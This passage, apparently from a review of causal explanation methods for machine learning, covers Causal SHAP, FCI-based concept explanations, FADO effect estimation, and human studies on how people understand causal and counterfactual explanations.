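### Weighting scores by estimated effects

*Causal SHAP* uses a discovered graph to calculate attribution scores. The PC algorithm finds the graph, and another algorithm, IDA, estimates how strong each arrow is. Where PC leaves a direction open, IDA considers the different graphs that fit and calculates a possible effect for each. Causal SHAP averages these effects, multiplies the averages along each path to the outcome, and adds up the paths to get a total effect $W_i$ for each feature. It then multiplies a causal Shapley value by the weight

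$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|}$$

and rescales all the scores so that they again add up to the difference between the output and the baseline.

In a simulated example, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer, and both make people drink more coffee, which is harmless. KernelSHAP, which computes marginal scores, gave coffee 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it 0. Applying SHAP to smoking and stress alone gave smoking a reference score of 5.22, compared with 5.35 from Causal SHAP and 3.24 from KernelSHAP.

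A score of 0 for coffee is right if the question is about lung cancer. But KernelSHAP's score suggests that the trained model used coffee to predict the risk. If it did, 0 is wrong as a description of the model. Causal SHAP compares better with the reference here because the reference leaves coffee out.

The results on real data are weaker. The researchers used two medical datasets whose true graphs are unknown, added features in order of importance, and measured how well the model distinguished patients with and without the disease. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 for irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 for colorectal cancer, compared with 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best competing methods. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs, and any feature that improves prediction raises the score, whether or not it is a cause.

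The weights don't depend on the signs of the estimated effects, so each weighted score has the same sign as its Shapley value. Rescaling the scores can reverse these signs. Suppose two features have causal Shapley values of +10 and −9, which puts the output 1 point above the baseline. If their weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted scores are +2 and −7.2, which add up to −5.2. To make them add up to +1, the method divides both by −5.2, which gives about −0.4 and +1.4, so the feature that raised the output now has a negative score and the one that lowered it has a positive score.

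Causal SHAP also assumes that no hidden variables influence the data. Its developers plan to drop this assumption by using a different discovery algorithm, FCI (Fast Causal Inference), which Sani and colleagues had already used to explain predictions.

### Allowing for hidden common causes

Hidden common causes are especially likely when an explanation uses concepts instead of the model's own inputs. The inputs of an image classifier are pixels, but a useful explanation might mention the shape of a bird's wings. Whoever chooses these concepts may leave out an important one, such as the lighting, and this can distort even a causal Shapley value. Sani and colleagues give an example in which leaving out a variable that affects both a feature and the output makes the feature's calculated score exactly zero, when the correct score is not zero.

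Their method needs a list of concepts for each image and the model's output for that image, but no access to the inside of the model. FCI then learns a graph over the concepts and the output. It removes lines by testing for independence, as PC does, but it uses more kinds of link because two variables may share an unrecorded cause. The only background knowledge that Sani and colleagues add is that the model's output cannot affect what is in the picture. Three kinds of link to the output are then possible:

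| Link | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Concept → output | The concept is a cause of the output |
| Concept ↔ output | The concept is not a cause, but a hidden variable affects both |
| Concept ∘→ output | The concept may be a cause, a hidden variable may affect both, or both may be true |

These links have no sign or strength, and they describe the model's behaviour over many images, not the reasons for one prediction. An arrow shows that the concept affects the output, but not whether it does so directly or through something else. If the data cannot rule out hidden common causes anywhere, every link may be of the uncertain kind.

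Sani and colleagues first tested the method on simulated images of bars, circles and triangles. The classifier used only the vertical and horizontal bars, but triangles appeared more often in images with a horizontal bar. When the researchers left horizontal bars off the list of concepts, FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the output. It connected triangles to the output with a double-headed arrow, which showed that the classifier did not use triangles and that the list was missing something relevant. A method based on association would have rated triangles as important.

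They also explained a neural network that sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy. Across 50 random resamples of the data, the concepts that FCI most often identified as causes or possible causes included wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. This frequency counts both certain and uncertain links, so a high value does not rule out a hidden common cause. These concepts are plausible, but nobody knows which ones the network used.

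The evidence from chest X-rays is weaker. A network distinguished 120 images showing pneumonia from 120 others with 75% accuracy, and FCI consistently linked three conditions to its output: fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung tissue and infiltration. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia. But they had chosen the other 120 images from those whose reports had no findings. The three conditions could therefore appear only in the pneumonia images, which would associate them with the output of any reasonably accurate classifier.

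#### Concepts in text

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, but programs can compute many of them for text. In *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis*, Robeer, Bex and colleagues applied the same approach to a language model that classified Reddit comments as positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. They used 24 features, such as a comment's length, whether it contained an emoji, and how many of its words expressed joy or referred to men or women. They learned a separate graph for each class, contrasting it with the other three, because the features that make a comment positive may not matter for other classes.

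The true graph is unknown, so Robeer and colleagues tested the method in other ways. They trained a second model to predict the language model's output from the 24 features. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 60% for the positive class but only 3% for the ambiguous class. The features therefore contain little information about why the language model classified a comment as ambiguous, and a missing arrow in the graph for that class is weak evidence that there is no effect.

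The features for names, religion and gender scored 1% for the positive class and 0% for the negative and ambiguous classes. Robeer and colleagues take this as a sign that these features barely affect the model when it separates one class from the rest. But a rare word could change the output every time it appears and still do little to predict the output over thousands of comments. An auditor looking for bias would do better to change the word and run the model again.

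To measure stability, the researchers compared each graph with others learned from random 80% samples of the data. The average agreement was 0.988 out of 1. This score measures only whether the graphs link the same pairs of variables, so it does not show that the causal directions are stable.

### Estimating effects without a graph

An analyst who wants only the effect of each feature may not need a graph at all. The neural network in *FADO* estimates these effects directly from a table of data. The researchers generated training tables from 11 families of simulated causal models. They knew the true effects in each simulation and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict them from the table. For a new table, it returns an estimate for each feature of

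$$\tau_i = \frac{E[Y\mid do(X_i=+1)] - E[Y\mid do(X_i=-1)]}{\sigma_Y}$$

This measure is the total effect of moving a feature from one standard deviation below its average to one above, in standard deviations of the outcome. Its sign shows the direction of the effect, but the measure does not separate direct from indirect effects.

The researchers compared several methods on 500 new simulated models of each type. These are the correlations between the estimated and true effects for models with five features:

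| Simulated data | FADO | LiNGAM | NOTEARS | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, normal noise | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Linear, other noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Polynomial | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Hidden common causes | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

LiNGAM was slightly better where its assumptions held, and FADO was better everywhere else. SHAP's low correlations don't show that it describes a predictor badly, because the comparison didn't test that. The comparison also favours FADO, which was trained on data from the same kinds of simulation.

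FADO's dependence on its simulations matters most when the data don't determine an arrow's direction. It is trained to estimate the average effect across all the simulated models that fit a table. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, τ is 1.2 if X affects Y and 0 if Y affects X. If these are the only possibilities and the simulations contain both equally often, FADO's best estimate under this training is 0.6. This is wrong whichever way the arrow points, and more records will not correct it. Changing the mixture of simulations would change the estimate, even with the same data.

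FADO's results on real data were mixed. It was good at ignoring columns of pure noise. In small simulated examples, it also correctly gave variables caused by the outcome an effect of about 0. But it failed when the researchers added such a variable to data from an e-mail marketing experiment. It estimated the variable's effect on website visits as +1.03, although the true effect was 0. It estimated the e-mail's effect as −0.01, which was lower than the experiment had measured.

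FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured treatment effects in data from 124 randomised trials, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, a network designed to estimate the effect of one known treatment. Random assignment ensures that nothing else affects who gets the treatment, so these trials do not test the hardest cases. The researchers recommend FADO for ranking features and identifying which are causes, not for estimating the size of an effect. They suggest that Causal Articulation Theory could turn its output into sentences. These could state the direction of each total effect, but showing the path it takes through other variables would require a graph.

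### Reporting uncertainty about the graph

Some parts of an explanation stay the same whichever graph is right. Marginal scores describe the model alone, so they do not depend on the arrows between real features. Some statements about the world are also safe, as the two graphs that remained for Hans show. Take Dhami and Kersting's equations for their simulated patients, without the carry-over between years and with normal noise. Both graphs then fit the data equally well, but they imply different effects:

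| | If nutrition affects health | If health affects nutrition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of health on mobility | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total effect of age on mobility | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Direct effect of age on health | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Effect of nutrition on mobility | +0.3 | 0 |

In both graphs, health is the only direct cause of mobility, and the total effect of age is the same because nothing on the list affects age. But the direct effect of age on health has opposite signs in the two graphs. For an old patient in poor health, the rules would produce "because his age is high" with one graph and "although his age is high" with the other.

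A program could calculate the explanation for every graph that fits the data and state as fact only what they all share. Where the graphs give different effects, it could report a range, such as 0 to +0.3 for the effect of nutrition on mobility. IDA already produces a set of possible effects, but Causal SHAP averages them. A program could also put FCI's links into words, for example "may affect" for an uncertain link and "shares an unknown cause with" for a double-headed arrow.

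Resampling the data, as Sani and colleagues do, measures a different uncertainty, the kind that comes from having too few records. FADO's estimates varied more between resamples for features with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.90, although the resulting confidence intervals were not reliable. But if two graphs fit equally well, a program may choose the same wrong one in every resample. Comparing the graphs that fit avoids this problem and identifies what to ask an expert. For these patients, knowing whether diet affects health or the reverse would settle every row of the table.

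## Whether people understand and use these explanations

An explanation can state every direction and route correctly without helping its reader. As part of studying their method, Zečević and colleagues surveyed 22 people about four everyday examples, each with two to four variables, such as altitude and temperature. For each pair of variables, participants said whether one affected the other and which was the cause. If a variable had several causes, they also judged how strong each one was. They saw only names, pictures and short descriptions, so they had to rely on their own experience.

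The participants' answers fell into a few clusters and varied more when there were more variables. The researchers combined the answers into typical graphs and generated explanations from those graphs. In three of the four examples, these explanations matched the ones from the true model. For Hans, the explanation from the participants' graph listed old age as harmful and good nutrition as helpful, whereas the one from NOTEARS, which used only data, listed his good food habits as harmful.

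The survey measured agreement about graphs. Participants weren't asked to read the generated sentences, so the survey can't show whether people understand them, trust them or make better decisions with them. Zečević and colleagues also take the agreement as evidence that people think in causal graphs. This evidence is weak because participants answered questions about pairs of variables and directions, and answers to such questions will always form a graph.

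In a medical example, some participants took "pre-condition" to mean a long history of illness and others took it to mean good general health, so they gave its effect on recovery opposite signs, although they may have agreed about the facts. In the example about Hans, some thought that food affects mobility by providing energy. Energy was not on the list, so they were unsure whether to draw an arrow from food to mobility. They should have drawn one under the usual definition, which counts an effect as direct if no *listed* variable lies in between. A reader who sees the word "directly" in an explanation may not know this definition.

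The overall comparison of the two kidney stone treatments is misleading because a patient's condition affects the choice of treatment, but nobody drew an arrow from condition to treatment. The most common graph still produced the correct explanation, that a patient failed to recover because of his poor condition, although he had treatment. The explanation leaves out any link between the two causes, so it is the same with or without the arrow.

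### How people follow a chain of influence

Henrion and Druzdzel based their explanations partly on recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved problems, including the one about Harry's sneezing. Most participants easily worked out the direction of each effect. They judged that the paw marks made a cold less likely and that the barking made it more likely again, and they hardly ever used numbers. This suggests that people can follow plus and minus signs through several steps, even when two causes compete to explain the same effect.

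The participants used two strategies. Some passed the effect of each new fact from one event to the next, as the sign-passing method does. More often, they imagined one or two complete stories, such as one in which Harry has a cold and is in a house with a dog and no cat, and compared how likely the stories were. The second strategy saves effort but can lead to serious errors if a person overlooks a likely story. An explanation that goes through a graph arrow by arrow therefore follows the strategy they used less often.

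This is early evidence about how people reason, and the description of the study does not include the number of participants. The participants solved problems themselves, which is different from reading a program's solution.

Henrion and Druzdzel also reviewed research on verbal descriptions of probability. People mean different things by the same phrase, and the meaning also depends on the subject. For example, nuclear safety engineers mean something quite different by "uncommon" than physicians do. Henrion and Druzdzel's program can therefore print a number after each phrase, as in "commonly (p=0.8)". The word "mostly" in a structural causal explanation may need a number for the same reason.

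### Comparing "because" with "if"

Controlled experiments have mostly compared kinds of sentence. In these studies, a *causal* explanation gives a reason for a decision, and a *counterfactual* one describes a change that would have reversed it. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reviews the earlier work. Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami gave people explanations of why a system did something, why it did not do something else, how to get a certain result, or what would happen if an input changed. All four kinds helped people predict and diagnose the system's behaviour better than no explanation did, but the "what if" kind had no appreciable advantage over the others.

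Warren and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 127 people and a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five features: units of alcohol, time spent drinking, weight, gender, and whether the person has a full stomach. Participants guessed the app's answer in 40 cases. After each guess they saw the correct answer and one of three texts:

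- **Counterfactual (41 people):** with 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit.
- **Causal (43 people):** John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- **No explanation (43 people):** John is over the limit.

They then predicted the app's answers in 40 new cases without any feedback, and rated their satisfaction and trust. The accuracy figures below cover all 80 cases:

| | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
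| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (total rating) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (total rating) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Only the difference in accuracy between the counterfactual group and the group with no explanation was statistically significant. The causal explanations may still have helped a little, because the sample was chosen to detect medium-sized effects and could easily have missed a gain of two percentage points. All three groups did only moderately well, given that half the cases were over the limit and guessing would be right about half the time.

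The ratings differed more. People given causal explanations were significantly less satisfied with them than people given counterfactual ones, and trusted the app less. People given no explanation gave ratings in between, which did not differ significantly from those of either group. Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal explanation disappointed people because it only repeated a value they had already seen, whereas the counterfactual gave them a new value to compare with it.

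The counterfactual sentence also shows the direction of the effect. If John would have been under the limit after drinking for 120 minutes, then spreading the same drinks over a longer time helps. "Because he drank for 90 minutes" doesn't show whether 90 minutes was too long or too short. Direction may therefore explain part of the advantage of counterfactuals, but the experiment cannot confirm this because the counterfactual sentences added a direction, an alternative value and a different outcome together.

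#### Explanations that do state a direction

Four later experiments, with 720 participants in total, used causal sentences that did indicate a direction, for instance by giving "many units" of alcohol as the reason. Some participants learned about the drink-driving app, and others about a fictional app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical app was the drink-driving app with its features renamed.

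In the first experiment, people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but the groups given each kind predicted the app's decisions in new cases equally well. Familiarity with the subject mattered more, and people predicted correctly 66% of the time for alcohol but 56% for chemicals.

In the second experiment, participants imagined that the new cases described themselves, and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, the counterfactual group made better decisions overall, but the causal group did better in cases where it was unsafe to go ahead. The experimenters suggest that people learn most from sentences that mention the bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions it when the person was under the limit ("would have been over"), and a causal sentence mentions it when the person was over the limit.

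These results give no general reason to prefer one kind of sentence. They also leave the main features of a structural causal explanation untested. Every sentence named a single feature, so none described a route through another variable, contrasted a "because" with an "although", or identified the most important of several causes. No group received importance scores. A better test would give one group importance scores and another group directions and routes for the same predictions, then ask both to predict what the model would do if an input changed.

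### Satisfaction is not understanding

How much people like an explanation is a poor guide to how much they have learned from it. Byrne says in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems* (2024) that people's preferences for counterfactual explanations do not fully match the accuracy of their predictions. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual explanations made people better at predicting an AI system's decisions without reliably increasing their confidence or trust.

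The mismatch is more dangerous when an explanation satisfies people without helping them understand. In one experiment that Warren and colleagues review, an app recommended insulin doses and explained them with rules. Compared with users who saw no explanation, those who saw the rules thought they understood the app better, but they were no better at predicting its recommendations. They also tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

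Structural causal explanations carry this risk because even a wrong graph produces fluent sentences. Researchers would not detect the problem if they only asked readers whether the sentences were clear and convincing. They would also need to include some wrong explanations and check whether readers noticed the errors.

Many methods have never been tested on people. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation. Only 21% of the papers included any user testing, and about 7% tested specific properties of the proposed method.

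### Taking a cause of the prediction for a cause in the world

A person may understand a model well and still draw the wrong conclusion about a patient. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, gives the example of a model that warns of sepsis. An explanation tool reports that low blood pressure contributed most to the warning. This shows only that the model used the blood pressure reading, but a clinician may naturally conclude, perhaps correctly, that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure and that treatment is urgent.

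In another example, a model correctly detects a brain tumour on a scan, but the explanation highlights the patient's eyeball. No doctor would conclude that the eyeball caused the tumour, so the explanation exposes a fault in the model. The blood pressure explanation is more likely to mislead because it fits what doctors already know about sepsis.

Some researchers conclude that such explanations may do more harm than good in medicine. CHAI replies that clinicians are used to fine distinctions and, once they know about this one, can decide for themselves how useful an explanation is. Knowing what the model relied on can also help them decide how much to trust the model. As CHAI presents the argument, neither side relies on data about what clinicians conclude.

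The last two of the four experiments provide some indirect evidence. The researchers reversed all the app's decisions and changed the explanations to match, so that drinking less, for example, could put someone over the limit. After seeing 16 such cases, one set of participants predicted the app's decisions in 16 new ones. Their predictions matched the app's decisions only 42% of the time for alcohol, which is worse than guessing, and 52% of the time for chemicals. Those who knew something about alcohol seem to have predicted the true answer instead of the app's reversed one.

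The participants also confused the model with the world, but in the opposite direction to the clinician. They took what they knew about alcohol for a description of the app. They may also have assumed that the app was meant to be accurate and would do better in the new cases. The result suggests that people may not keep the model and the world apart without help. It does not show that clinicians would make the same mistake, because the participants were members of the public with no training in the distinction.

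Researchers could test this more directly by asking readers how the predicted mobility of the 90-year-old in the earlier example would change in two cases. Changing only the age on the form to 60 would raise it by 3 points. If the patient really were 60, it would rise by 9, because their health would be better too. Readers who expect the same change in both cases have missed the distinction. Researchers could also compare trained and untrained readers, and test whether it helps to write "the model's estimate is low because" instead of "his mobility is low because".

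### What the listener already knows

The experiments gave everybody in a group the same kind of explanation. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, argue that the best explanation depends on what the listener knows and wants to do. In their model, the listener considers several causal situations possible. The statement "F because X" rules out every situation in which X was not an actual cause of F. The listener then makes whatever choice now looks best. A helpful speaker who knows the true situation picks the message m with the highest value of

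$$U(m) - \mathrm{Cost}(m)$$

where U(m) is how well the listener's choice turns out after hearing m, and the cost is the effort of producing and understanding it. The explanation is good to the extent that the listener does better with it than without it.

For example, a house with a thatched roof burns down during a drought, and it would not have burned down without both the thatch and the drought. A neighbour whose roof is also thatched wants to know whether to replace it. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are both true, and each rules out one of the four causal structures the neighbour considers possible, but only the first explanation helps the neighbour decide.

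#### How long the sentence should be

The same calculation shows when stating the route of an effect is useful. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient is old and in poor health, and thinks age is equally likely to have harmed the patient's health through poor nutrition or in some other way. A special diet has a value of 1 point if nutrition is the route and −2 points if it is not. Its expected value is −0.5, so the doctor would not prescribe it.

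| Explanation | Doctor's choice | Result if nutrition is the route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No diet | 0 |
| "His health is bad because he is old" | No diet | 0 |
| "His health is bad because old age has worsened his nutrition" | Diet | +1 |

The longer sentence is better if the extra effort subtracts less than 1 point. For a physiotherapist who has no say over the patient's diet, the two sentences are equally useful, so the shorter one is better. A program that always names every cause, or always stops after the first, will therefore suit only some readers.

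A program often has no information about what its reader has to decide. Harding and colleagues suggest that a speaker in this position should favour causes that would let the listener change the result in as many circumstances as possible. This assumption reproduces a pattern found in experiments on how people choose causes. When an event needs two causes, people tend to name the more unusual one, and when either would be enough, they tend to name the more usual one. This supports the account as a description of ordinary conversation, but does not yet show that it would improve explanations of AI systems.

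#### What a listener infers from an omission

It is usually better to mention causes the listener does not know about. Hans's doctor has his age on file and may need to hear only how it affected his mobility. But repeating a known cause can be informative. In one of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob arrives late and finds Charlie annoyed. Bob knows his lateness is part of the reason, but wonders whether Charlie is also annoyed about a forgotten birthday. If a friend says "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday was not a reason, since the friend would otherwise have mentioned it.

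Readers who expect a program to mention everything useful may draw wrong conclusions from what it leaves out. For example, the structural causal explanation of the 90-year-old's low prediction did not mention that age affects health. Such a reader would conclude that age does not act through health, although most of its effect does.

#### Which cause should come first

The account can also extend to the order of the clauses. A busy reader may stop early, so the first clause should contain what is most useful and least familiar to that reader. The sentence about Hans starts with his bad health and then works back to his age and nutrition, so a doctor who already knows his health is bad learns nothing from the first clause.

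Working backwards from effect to cause may also make the sentence harder to follow. Henrion and Druzdzel note that people reason more easily from cause to effect than the reverse, and they saw this in their recordings too. This favours putting the cause first, as in "Old age has damaged Hans's health, and his poor health limits his mobility." Their evidence concerns reasoning, so someone would still need to test whether readers find this order easier.

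Harding and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred earlier causes in a chain to later ones. Following that preference, an explanation with room for only one cause would name Hans's age. His doctor might still prefer to hear about his health because, unlike his age, it can improve.
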